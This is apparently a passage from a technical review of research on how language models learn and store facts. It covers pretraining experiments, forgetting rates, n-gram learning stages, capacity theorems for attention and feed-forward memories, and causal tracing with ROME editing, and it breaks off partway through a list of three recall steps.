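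Ordinary accuracy doesn't separate recall from shortcuts. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined facts that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, completes correctly, and found 510 answers that may have come from shortcuts. In 355 of these, the wording of the prompt may have been enough to suggest the answer, so a model that ignored the subject could also get them right.

### Invented facts in the middle of pretraining

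In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first controlled studies. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. They then resumed pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the original training data but replaced a small part of some batches with the passages.

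A third of the passages appeared ten times in identical words, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different words, and the rest appeared once. For each passage, the model had to complete 15 sentences: five copied from the passage, five reworded, and five that combined information from several of its sentences. After every step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of the correct ending.

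That log probability rose right after each exposure and peaked within 50 steps. It then sank until the next exposure, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated. The share of the gain that remained fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps t since the last peak:

$$\text{share}(t_2)\approx\text{share}(t_1)-a\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

With a = 0.23, for example, the model loses 23% of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 23% between steps 100 and 1,000. The table gives the results on reworded test sentences for the checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens:

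| Model and passages | Gain lost per tenfold increase in steps | Projected point at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, different words | 23% | 87 billion tokens |
| 7B, identical words | 25% | 95 billion tokens |
| 1B, different words | 26% | 22 billion tokens |
| 1B, identical words | 22% | 39 billion tokens |
| 7B, different words, batch 16 times smaller | 32% | 2.5 billion tokens |

The last column is an extrapolation. At the normal batch size, 87 billion tokens is about 21,000 steps, but Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the exposures ended.

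Each exposure raised the log probability more in the larger model. Identical wording gave larger immediate gains than varied wording, even on the reworded test sentences. Chang and colleagues report that the gains from identical wording faded faster, so both kinds of passage ended at a similar level. They suggest this is why removing duplicates from training data helps. The evidence for faster fading is mixed, since the gains from varied wording faded faster in the 1B model in the table.

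The batch-size effect also looks smaller when counted in steps. With small batches, the projected gain disappears after about 9,400 steps instead of 21,000. Most of the difference in tokens arises because each small batch contains fewer tokens.

Forgetting implies a limit on how rare a fact can be and still be learned. The linear toy model has no such limit, because under gradient flow it eventually learns even rare subjects, though more slowly. If gains disappear after 87 billion tokens, a model can't accumulate them for a fact that appears less often than that. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, a fact would need about 20 evenly spaced appearances to meet that rate. Chang and colleagues propose that such a threshold explains why models miss rare facts, but they expect it to vary from fact to fact.

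### Was there a plateau for the new facts?

The log probability rose most at the first exposure and by roughly equal amounts at later ones. If the model had been near a saddle point, the first few exposures should have had almost no effect. The new facts therefore had no visible plateau of their own, as one would expect if the model already had a recall circuit that worked for new names.

Exposures were also no more effective after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. If the circuit had still been improving over that period, later checkpoints should have gained more from each exposure. The 1B model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint, and Chang and colleagues suggest that small models may need more pretraining before they can learn facts stably.

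The experiment began too late to observe the circuit forming. It also can't separate learning what kind of ending fits from learning which ending is right, as a real test must, because either could raise the probability of the correct ending.

A steady rise in log probability also doesn't rule out a plateau in accuracy. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, and its log probability rises by half a nat per exposure, net of forgetting. Its loss falls steadily, from 6.9 to 6.4 to 5.9, but its probability takes about 12 exposures to reach one half. Until around then, the model would usually give some other answer.

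Later work measured models' answers as well as probabilities. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, for example, tested models with multiple-choice questions. These questions list the possible answers, so they can't show when a model learns what type of answer to give.

### When real facts appear

Three studies tracked facts through the same pretraining run of OLMo-7B, so their results can be placed on one timeline. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,197 facts from 12 relations in 12 languages. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 facts from 10 relations and scored only the first token of each answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often subjects and answers had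 appeared together in the training data by each of eight checkpoints.

| Training tokens | Finding | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 20–41 billion | A fact's frequency only weakly predicts whether the model recalls it | Liu and colleagues |
| 105 billion | Accuracy first reaches 80% for places, languages and sports | Hakimi and colleagues |
| 125 billion | Recall rises closely with the logarithm of frequency (correlation 0.95) | Liu and colleagues |
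| 209 billion | Accuracy in English is about 80% | Liu and colleagues |
| 294 billion | Accuracy first reaches 80% for people's names | Hakimi and colleagues |

English accuracy hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion tokens. By then, Liu and colleagues could usually predict whether the model knew a fact by counting the documents in which its subject and answer occurred together. They predicted that the model knew the fact if there were at least 108 such documents and didn't know it otherwise, which was correct for about 82% of the English facts.

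Merullo and colleagues show more directly that the number of times a fact appears determines when a model learns it. They tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's own computation from subject to answer. In one test, they edited the model's internal vector for Miles Davis and checked whether the answer changed from "trumpet" to another musician's instrument, such as "guitar". This measures knowledge of subjects, because the edit wouldn't change the instrument if the model's answer didn't depend on who the musician was.

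These edits almost always worked once the subjects and answers of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, or about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Some relations had passed the threshold by the earliest checkpoint tested, at 41 billion tokens, while others passed it much later but at a similar count. This agrees with the toy models, in which a subject's appearances drive its learning. But a good linear map isn't necessary for recall. After seeing five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the edits worked only 44% of the time and each star had appeared with its constellation about 21 times.

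All these counts are approximate, because a document can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that this overcounting may be why facts seem to need more exposures in natural text than in controlled experiments.

Frequency also explains less in some languages than in others. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean typically levelled off within 2,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens, while accuracy in Catalan, French and Spanish continued to improve. Liu and colleagues found that when a fact was rare in one language but common in English, the English training data sometimes helped the model answer questions about it in the other language. This transfer happened mainly early in pretraining, and mostly for relations that involve names. Names often have the same spelling in languages that share an alphabet,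 so training on one language can strengthen associations that are useful in another. This transfer doesn't occur in the toy models, because each subject is a separate token.

The measured time of learning also depends on the question format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of cases where the model could already answer correctly about a fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, it still failed on that fact in the second format at the expected checkpoint. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. Real facts therefore don't have a single moment of learning, and a plateau measured with one kind of question may end earlier or later with another.

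### The right type before the right answer?

Hakimi and colleagues come closest to testing the relation-only stage. They also recorded whether the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. For people's names, top-ten accuracy was much higher than top-one accuracy from about 273 billion tokens onward. They conclude that the model had found a pool of relevant candidates but still had to rank them correctly.

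This is better evidence of partial knowledge of the subject than of a relation-only stage. Thousands of people have written books or directed films, so a model that ignored the title would rarely have the right person in its top ten, unless many names shared a first token. But a model that ignored the athlete could list ten popular sports and nearly always include the right one. Because the same score means different things for different relations, a test needs a baseline for each relation that ignores the subject.

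Two other observations are consistent with a relation-only stage but don't establish it. Merullo and colleagues note that early checkpoints often predict the same token for many prompts, as they would if they ignored the subject. But that token could be a common word such as "the" instead of an answer of the right type. The weak correlation that Liu and colleagues found at 20–41 billion tokens would make sense if early correct answers were guesses, because a guess depends on how common the answer is, regardless of the subject. They didn't test this explanation.

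These studies could also have missed a stage in which the model learns what type of answer to give. Merullo and colleagues put examples of the relation in each prompt, and the model can get the type of answer from those examples. Hakimi and colleagues took their first snapshot at 20 billion tokens, or 5,000 steps, and the model could already have learned the types of answer by then.

### Changes inside the model

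Hakimi and colleagues also traced which of OLMo-7B's 1,024 attention heads contributed to its predictions. They called a head general if it contributed across the tokens of the test sentences, and used separate labels for heads that contributed mainly to answers about one relation or one fact.

| Type of head | At 20 billion tokens | In the final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one relation's answers | 8 | 78 |
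| Specific to one fact's answer | 11 | 99 |

The model therefore relied mostly on general heads at first and added specialized ones later. But relation heads and fact heads were both rare at the first snapshot and grew at a similar rate, so relation heads did not come first. The set of fact heads also kept changing. Even in the last two snapshots, only 20% of the heads that had this role in either one had it in both. Some of this turnover may be noise, because the label depends on a head's contribution to only a few tokens. The feed-forward layers kept their roles more consistently, which fits the idea that they store information while attention changes how the model retrieves it.

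*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on new facts and found a pattern closer to the toy prediction. In the middle and deeper layers, relation heads became less common, while "mover" heads, which help extract information about the subject, became more common. These models had already finished their original pretraining, so the pattern may not reflect how recall first develops.

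### From single words to longer contexts

The best-documented stages in real pretraining concern n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. A unigram model predicts from overall token frequencies alone, a bigram model from the previous token, and a trigram model from the previous two. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that early in training, the predictions of all four models it studied moved toward unigram frequencies and then away from them. According to *Position* (2026), which reviews this research, predictions soon afterwards resemble those of a bigram model, then a trigram model, and so on. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found consistent phases in three architectures, though it tested two of them only in small models.

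Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured the progression in a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. For each prediction, he found the rule based on n-gram counts that matched it best, and he varied how many tokens of context the rules could use. The model's predictions first moved closer to all the rules. Later they moved away from the rules limited to four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to those that used six or seven. Results from a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia supported these findings.

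The model keeps the early statistics as it learns more. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched Pythia 1B for a small set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions. These weights matched bigram predictions best more than 2,000 steps after the whole model had begun to move away from them. Similarly, in the toy models, the relation weights stay in place while the subject weights grow.

N-gram stages can cause a model to learn the relation before the subject. In "Rio de Janeiro is part of the country of", the last few words indicate that a country comes next, but which country depends on the earlier words. A model that learns short contexts first will therefore name countries without regard to the city for a while. Hakimi and colleagues' prompts have the same effect, since they end in phrases such as "in the city of" or "their name is".

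The causes could still differ. In the toy task, the subject and relation appear at random positions, so distance plays no part, and the model learns the relation first because it's more common. The two explanations make different predictions for "The capital of France is". A model using only the last two words would have the subject but not the relation, so it would favour words that often follow "France is". A model that learned the relation first, as in the toy task, would go through a stage of naming capitals.

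Frequency may explain both patterns, because short phrases recur more often than long ones. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour whatever occurs disproportionately often, and that this only looks like a preference for simple patterns.

Nguyen's method could also test the relation-only stage directly. His rules can replace a token with a wildcard, so the rule "capital of * is" gives the frequency of each answer in the text across all countries. If there is a relation-only stage, the model's predictions should first become close to those of this rule, then to those of the rule that includes "France". Nguyen reports averages over ordinary text and doesn't give separate results for facts.

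### Why loss curves can't settle the question

Total loss usually falls smoothly during pretraining, which seems to contradict a theory of plateaus. But a smooth total can hide a plateau for every fact. Imagine a million facts whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 1. Assume the model already knows the relations, each with eight equally common answers. Each fact then stays at the no-knowledge baseline of 2.08 nats until the model has seen it 30 times, and drops at once to zero. The average loss, with each fact weighted by its frequency, falls as follows:

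| Sentences about facts seen | Facts learned | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 4,300 | 10 | 1.66 |
| 43,000 | 100 | 1.33 |
| 430,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 4.3 million | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 43 million | 100,000 | 0.33 |

After the first few facts, each tenfold increase in training lowers the average loss by about a third of a nat. When the loss on the thousandth fact drops from 2.08 to zero, the average changes by only 0.00014. In real text the change would be even smaller, because most tokens aren't answers to factual questions.

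The curve can't confirm the theory either, because with these frequencies its slope doesn't depend on the shape of the individual facts' curves. If each fact's loss declined gradually from the first exposure, with no plateau, the average would still fall by a third of a nat per tenfold increase over most of this range.

A plateau caused by a missing recall circuit would be easier to see, because it would end for many facts at about the same time. But real text contains some very common facts, which should allow the circuit to form early in training. The model is still learning grammar and common phrases then, so the total loss is falling quickly, which could hide the plateau.

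Experiments confirm that averages hide such changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways and found abrupt improvements in arithmetic and English text that the overall loss hid. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that a version of the language model BERT learned to use contexts of different lengths in separate jumps while its overall loss fell smoothly.

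Average benchmark scores also hide differences between questions. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, divided 16,239 benchmark questions into stable and variable groups, based on how much their likelihood varied between models trained on web pages from different years. In the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, accuracy was similar on both groups. By the end of training, accuracy was higher on the variable questions in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points. This gap shrank to 1.4 points after the fullest set of controls, so most of it reflects difficulty.

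Loss can also be a misleading measure of how well a model has learned facts added after pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* describes a model whose loss fell steadily while its recall peaked and then collapsed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models could verify new facts before they could state them, and the loss curve did not show this gap.

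A fairer test would plot each fact's loss against the number of times the model has seen it, instead of training steps. Common and rare facts would then line up, and any shared plateau would be visible. Merullo and colleagues have built a tool that counts appearances in each batch of OLMo's training data. A direct test of the prediction would combine these counts with checkpoints from the first few thousand steps and use separate measures for the type of answer and the subject.

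## Can attention store facts as well as feed-forward layers?

In the toy transformer, attention can store facts as well as a feed-forward layer can, but it needs much larger embeddings when a relation has many possible answers, at least in the known construction. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either its attention matrices or its feed-forward layer is large enough. In both cases, attention also has to pick out the subject and the relation, because a feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

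### How much a single memory holds

Nichani and colleagues prove that a single d-by-d matrix with random embeddings can store N pairs if each input has its own output and d² exceeds N times a power of log N (Theorem 1). A plain sum of outer products achieves this. They also prove that a feed-forward layer with m hidden units can store N pairs when md exceeds N times a power of log N (Theorem 2). The matrix has d² parameters and the layer has 2md, so both can store a number of pairs nearly proportional to their parameter count.

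The proof of Theorem 1 follows the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the score of one particular wrong answer. Over random embeddings, the margin averages 1, and its variance is about

$$\frac{2}{d}+\frac{2N}{d^2}$$

The second term adds up the crosstalk from unrelated pairs. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a wrong answer outscores the correct one only if the margin falls almost seven standard deviations below its average. If the margins are roughly normally distributed, the expected number of errors across all 100 million combinations of an input and a wrong answer is below 0.001.

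This calculation depends on the outputs being distinct. An unrelated pair normally adds about 1/d to a wrong answer's score, but a pair whose output is that wrong answer adds about 1/√d, because only the inputs have to overlap. If many inputs share each answer, these larger terms add up, and the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about d.

### What the nonlinearity adds

A feed-forward layer can shrink crosstalk by raising overlaps to a power. In Nichani and colleagues' basic version of the construction, the first layer of weights is random and the second stores the pairs. With enough hidden units, the output is close to

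$$F(e_x)\approx\sum_{x'}u_{f(x')}\,(e_x\cdot e_{x'})^k$$

A linear memory is the case k = 1. The matching pair's overlap is 1 and stays 1 at any power, while an overlap of 0.03 shrinks to 0.00003 when k is 3. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where adding Peru put Tokyo ahead of Paris for the France query, cubing the overlaps puts Paris back ahead, by 0.82 to 0.58.

A feed-forward layer's width limits how many pairs it can store, because the layer approximates the power by averaging over random hidden units. The error in that average adds a variance proportional to N/(md), where N is the number of pairs, m is the number of hidden units and d is the embedding dimension. A wide layer can therefore store many pairs even if the embeddings are small. With d = 100, a square matrix can hold at most around 10,000 pairs, while a layer with 10,000 hidden units can hold up to around a million,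 ignoring constants and logarithms.

Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory and found that d² and md had to grow in proportion to N log N to reach 99% accuracy. When they fixed the number of possible outputs at 32, md had to grow only in proportion to N, because adding inputs no longer added wrong answers that the correct one had to outscore.

### Storing facts in attention

Suppose the facts to store are the capitals and currencies of France and Japan. In the attention-only construction, one head handles the two countries and another handles the two relations. For the prompt "France, capital", surrounded by noise, the steps are as follows:

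1. The end-of-sequence token supplies the query. In the country head, "France" and "Japan" get an attention score of about β, the end-of-sequence token gets β/2, and all other tokens get about zero.
2. Softmax turns these scores into weights. With β = 20 and 30 noise tokens, "France" receives more than 99.99% of the attention.
3. The head's value and output matrices turn "France" into the sum of the vectors for Paris and the euro, which are all the answers about France.
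4. The relation head finds "capital" in the same way and returns the sum of the vectors for Paris and Tokyo.
5. The model adds the two results and picks the answer with the highest score.

| Answer | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same weights give the yen a score of 2 for "Japan, currency". As in the linear memory described earlier, each fact exists only as the overlap between two sets of answers.

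Random embeddings add crosstalk to these whole numbers. The proof uses a model large enough to keep the error in each head's contribution to at most 1/5. The right answer then scores at least 8/5 and every other answer at most 7/5.

A larger dataset needs more heads, each covering a group of subjects or relations. If a prompt contains nothing from a head's group, the end-of-sequence token gets that head's highest attention score. The value matrix maps this token to zero, so the head adds nothing to the answer.

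### Storing facts in the feed-forward layer

In the other construction, attention finds the same two tokens, copies part of each token's vector into a separate half of the embedding space, and adds the two parts. The feed-forward layer alone then uses this sum to find the answer for the pair.

A linear layer could only add the subject match to the relation match. The feed-forward layer can multiply powers of the two overlaps, so a stored fact contributes only if both parts match. Setting aside crosstalk and overall scale, the four stored facts get these weights:

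| Stored fact | Subject overlap | Relation overlap | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital → Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| France, currency → euro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan, capital → Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan, currency → yen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer therefore returns the vector for Paris alone, whereas attention returned a mixture in which Paris was the strongest part.

A simpler layer could use one hidden unit per fact. The unit for France's capital, for example, would activate only if both "France" and "capital" were present. Each unit has d incoming and d outgoing weights, so this layer would need 2d parameters per fact. Nichani and colleagues' construction stores each fact across all the hidden units, which reduces the number of parameters per fact to a power of a logarithm.

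### How large each part must be

Theorem 3 gives the size conditions for storing facts in attention, and Theorem 4 gives them for storing facts in the feed-forward layer. With H heads of dimension d_h, attention has 4dHd_h parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the conditions are:

| | Facts in attention | Facts in the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension, d | At least R and at least D | Can be small |
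| Combined head dimension, Hd_h | At least S + R | At least S + R |
| Feed-forward size, md | No feed-forward layer needed | At least SR |

Theorem 4 also requires m to be at least the number of facts that share the most common answer.

The condition on Hd_h arises because the attention heads have to filter out noise tokens. Every subject and relation needs a head to handle it, and a head of dimension d_h can handle about d_h of them. This requirement comes partly from the toy task, where only a token's identity distinguishes a subject from noise. In ordinary text, a model can also use grammar and context to find the subject.

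The attention-only construction needs the condition on d because a vector of d numbers can represent only about d answers in superposition. In this construction, "France" maps to R answers at once, and "capital" maps to up to D.

For 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight answers per relation, attention would need d = 32 and Hd_h = 64, or 8,192 parameters, if we ignore constants and logarithms. With d = 16, the feed-forward version would need 4,096 attention parameters and 2,048 feed-forward parameters. Both parameter counts are reasonable for 1,024 facts.

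The invented biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used would be much harder to store in attention. If the dates of birth are random, about 43,000 different dates occur among the 64,000 people, so the construction in Theorem 3 would need d to be at least 43,000. It would then use about 11 billion parameters to store 384,000 facts. The theorem gives sizes that are sufficient, so a better attention-only construction might need far fewer parameters, but this one is efficient only if relations have few possible answers.

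### Trading parameters between the two parts

Nichani and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers, varying the number of heads, their combined dimension and the width of the feed-forward layer. For each model, they searched for the largest dataset it could recall with at least 99% accuracy. They increased the numbers of subjects and relations together, with eight possible answers for each relation.

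The number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, whatever the model's shape. The trend was similar when every subject had its own answer and when subjects far outnumbered relations. The theorems require either attention or the feed-forward layers to be large enough to hold all the facts. In the experiments, the two only needed enough combined capacity, which suggests that a trained model can divide its facts between them.

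Nichani and colleagues fixed a dataset with S = R = 32 and D = 8, then varied the sizes of attention and the feed-forward layers separately. Accuracy stayed near 100% when they removed parameters from one and added parameters to the other, as long as attention stayed above a minimum size. Below that size, larger feed-forward layers didn't help. The theorems predict this minimum, because attention has to find the subject and relation even when the feed-forward layers store the facts.

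These results support the prediction that either attention or feed-forward layers can store facts. They don't show where a given model stored its facts, because the experiment measured only accuracy.

### How many bits the facts take up

A model can't store more information than its weights can hold. This gives a lower limit on the loss of a single memory (Theorem 7). Suppose each of N inputs has a random answer from M possibilities, so recording one answer takes log₂ M bits. A model with B bits can record about B/log₂ M answers, and its average loss is at least ln M times the share of queries about the remaining inputs. With 10,000 equally common inputs and 1,024 possible answers, a 50,000-bit model can record half the answers, so its loss is at least about 3.5 nats.

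If some inputs are more common than others, a model does best by storing the most common ones. When frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, the loss can fall no faster than B^(1−α) as the number of bits B grows. With α = 1.5, a model needs at least four times as many bits to halve its loss.

Theorem 8 covers facts with a subject and a relation. To reach zero loss, a model needs at least

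$$B\ \ge\ SR\log_2 D+(1-c)\,RD\log_2\frac{|V|}{D}$$

bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of recording which of the relation's D answers is right for each subject. The second is the cost of recording which answers belong to each relation.

For the dataset with S = R = 32 and D = 8, the first term is 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 bits. The theorem requires more subjects and a larger vocabulary than this dataset has, but counting the possible datasets gives the same figure. Each of the 1,024 facts has eight possible answers, so there are 8^1,024, or 2^3,072, possible datasets, and a model needs 3,072 bits to distinguish them.

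If the 256 answers are also randomly sorted into 32 groups of eight, recording the groups takes about 1,200 more bits. A model in the relation-only stage has to store only those 1,200 bits, so it still lacks nearly three quarters of the information.

The constructions come within logarithmic factors of these limits without storing much information in each weight. Nichani and colleagues showed that a linear memory still works after rounding each weight to a number of bits proportional to log d. Some earlier constructions store N labels in only about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits.

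### Sharper limits for linear memories

Logarithmic factors can be large in practice. The proof of Theorem 1 requires d² to be at least a constant times N(ln N)⁴, and for 10,000 pairs the factor (ln N)⁴ is about 7,200. The exact threshold from Barnfield and colleagues is d² = 2N ln N, which makes the corresponding factor only about 18. Some matrix recalls every pair above this threshold, but no matrix does below it, however it is trained. The plain sum of outer products needs d² = 8N ln N, so the best matrix can store roughly four times as many pairs.

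The difference comes from how much the right answers' scores vary. In the plain sum, right and wrong scores both have a standard deviation of about σ = √N/d. The highest wrong score for an input is about σ√(2 ln N), and the lowest right score in the whole memory is about 1 − σ√(2 ln N). These are equal when σ√(2 ln N) = 1/2, which gives the factor of 8.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain that the best matrix does better because it brings all the right scores to nearly the same level, just above the highest wrong score. Only the wrong scores then vary much, so σ√(2 ln N) can rise to 1, which gives the 2.

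For d = 1,000, these formulas give a capacity of about 13,000 pairs for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix. The second figure is probably too low, because the threshold is exact only for extremely large memories. In Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments, trained matrices stored more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the figure to about 67,000.

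Giorlandino and colleagues also calculated the capacity of a matrix built from two narrower ones, as in attention, where a head's value and output matrices pass everything through only d_h dimensions. Measured by N ln N, a matrix limited to d/2 dimensions has 92% of the full capacity, and one limited to d/4 dimensions has 62%. The latter has half as many parameters as the full matrix, so narrow heads don't lose capacity per parameter. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that these capacities are achievable, but their proof that nothing higher is possible covers only a simplified problem, in which each input has its own separate set of wrong answers.

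A memory can hold more pairs if the right answer only has to rank near the top. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can hold about 120,000 pairs while keeping the right answer in the top 1% for nearly all of them, according to Barnfield and colleagues' formula. A ranking in the top 1% could be enough for an early layer if later layers narrow down the candidates.

### More efficient feed-forward memories

The gap between proof and practice was much wider for feed-forward layers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate that Theorem 2 requires about F(log F)¹² parameters to guarantee storage of F facts, while the information limit is about F log F.

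Their own construction reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, when the answer vectors are well spread. It first compresses each answer vector to a list of numbers whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the number of answers. The hidden layer computes this list for each input, using about two parameters per number, and a final matrix expands it into a full-size vector. The list is just long enough to tell the answers apart, so the number of parameters per fact grows only logarithmically with the number of answers.

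Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reach the same scaling with a construction closer to the original associative memory. The layer multiplies two random projections of the input entry by entry, then stores a sum of outer products between the answers and the resulting hidden vectors. This approximately squares the overlaps between inputs. The smallest margin is at least about

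$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where C is a constant, so recall works once md is a sufficiently large multiple of F log F. For the same number of facts, Nichani and colleagues' construction needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the most efficient version of this one. That is a large difference, but far smaller than eleven extra powers of a logarithm would suggest.

Garcia and colleagues also found that a feed-forward layer inside a transformer needs a safety margin. Attention never isolates the subject perfectly, so the layer receives a slightly distorted input. In their experiments, a layer could recall every fact when given exact inputs but still fail inside the transformer. The transformer matched that accuracy only when the layer's smallest margin was well above zero.

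### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. For single memories, though, training does better than most of the constructions. Giorlandino and colleagues' linear memories, trained with Adam, far outperformed the plain sum of outer products. Trained feed-forward layers needed only a sixth to a tenth as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best construction.

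Training is harder when attention must learn what to ignore. Nichani and colleagues trained their transformers on 1,024 new 32-token prompts at each of about 16,000 steps, so data were plentiful. When data are limited, the trade-off between model size and number of examples reported in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* also applies to a model with a feed-forward layer. In the three-step experiments with short sequences, the required md grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, which is the best possible scaling. When sequence length grew as √V, md had to grow faster than V unless the number of examples rose from about V log V to V^1.5. For a vocabulary of 10,000, that is an increase from about 92,000 examples to a million, ignoring constants. A wider feed-forward layer allowed smaller embeddings but increased the total number of parameters.

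It is also unclear whether training stores facts in attention or in the feed-forward layer when both have room. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen feed-forward layer that already stored facts about books and their authors. They then replaced that layer with one in which 10% of the facts were different. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers for the changed facts and the old answers for the rest, with a combined score of 0.999 out of 1. Attention had therefore learned to find the right tokens, while the feed-forward layer stored the facts, as in Theorem 4.

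But the researchers had to encourage this division of labour. Dugan and colleagues froze attention's value and output matrices so that the transformer would use the feed-forward memory. In one of Garcia and colleagues' tests without such a safeguard, attention stored some of the facts too, so the total number stored was about two to eight times as high.

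## Where do trained language models keep their facts?

Most of the evidence suggests that language models store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers, and that attention weights hold a smaller share, which varies between models. The toy transformer doesn't predict this division because it can use either part, but parameter counts give a rough estimate. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) noted in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward layers contain two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. If both parts stored equally many facts per parameter, the feed-forward layers would hold about two-thirds of the facts.

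### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

The 2021 study treated each hidden unit of a feed-forward layer as one memory. The unit's incoming weights are its key, k, and its outgoing weights are its value, v. (These are not the key and value vectors of attention.) The layer's output is then

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where σ is the layer's nonlinear function. Without σ, this is the sum of outer products from the linear memory. In trained models, each key responded to recognizable patterns in the training text, and each value made certain next tokens more likely. Lower layers mostly picked up shallow patterns, and upper layers picked up patterns of meaning. A layer's output combined many memories, which later layers then refined.

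*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that these units are nearly as easy to interpret as the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's internal vectors into meaningful parts.

The idea that each unit holds one fact has fared less well, because it makes poor use of parameters. Garcia and colleagues show that a feed-forward layer also equals an associative memory spread over all its units. Take F example inputs and the layer's outputs for them. The layer's output for any new input z is exactly

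$$\text{FF}(z)=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\text{FF}(x_i)\,K(x_i,z)$$

where K measures how similar two inputs look to the hidden units, after correcting for correlations between units. The only condition is that the examples vary enough for that correction to exist. But the identity also holds for a layer with random weights, so it can't show that a particular layer contains facts.

### Causal tracing and editing

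Meng and colleagues looked for facts by damaging a model's input and repairing one part at a time. Their method, causal tracing, works as follows for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by":

1. Run the model normally and record its internal vectors. It answers "Apple".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Beats Music", so that the probability of "Apple" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one vector from the normal run. The rise in the probability of "Apple" measures that vector's effect.

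In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the decisive vectors came from middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then tested this location by rewriting facts there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the same editing method to a different architecture, traces it back to Kohonen's idea that any linear transformation can act as an associative memory. The method, ROME, takes the layer's second weight matrix W and the hidden vector k that the subject produces. It searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, then adds a matrix to W so that k returns v. The simplest such matrix is a single outer product:

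$$\Delta=\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^\top}{k\cdot k}$$

If two subjects have orthogonal vectors, editing one this way leaves the other untouched.

Meng and colleagues' edits worked best at the last subject token, and the new fact carried over to other wordings best when they edited middle layers, as tracing had suggested. When they edited attention in late layers, the model repeated the new statement by rote. Ordinary fine-tuning always taught GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the new fact, but nearly 90% of its answers about neighbouring subjects were then wrong.

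### Recall in three steps

Knowing which vectors matter doesn't explain how the model gets from a subject to one particular answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model answered correctly. They found three steps:

1. **Subject enrichment.** Early feed-forward layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at its last token.
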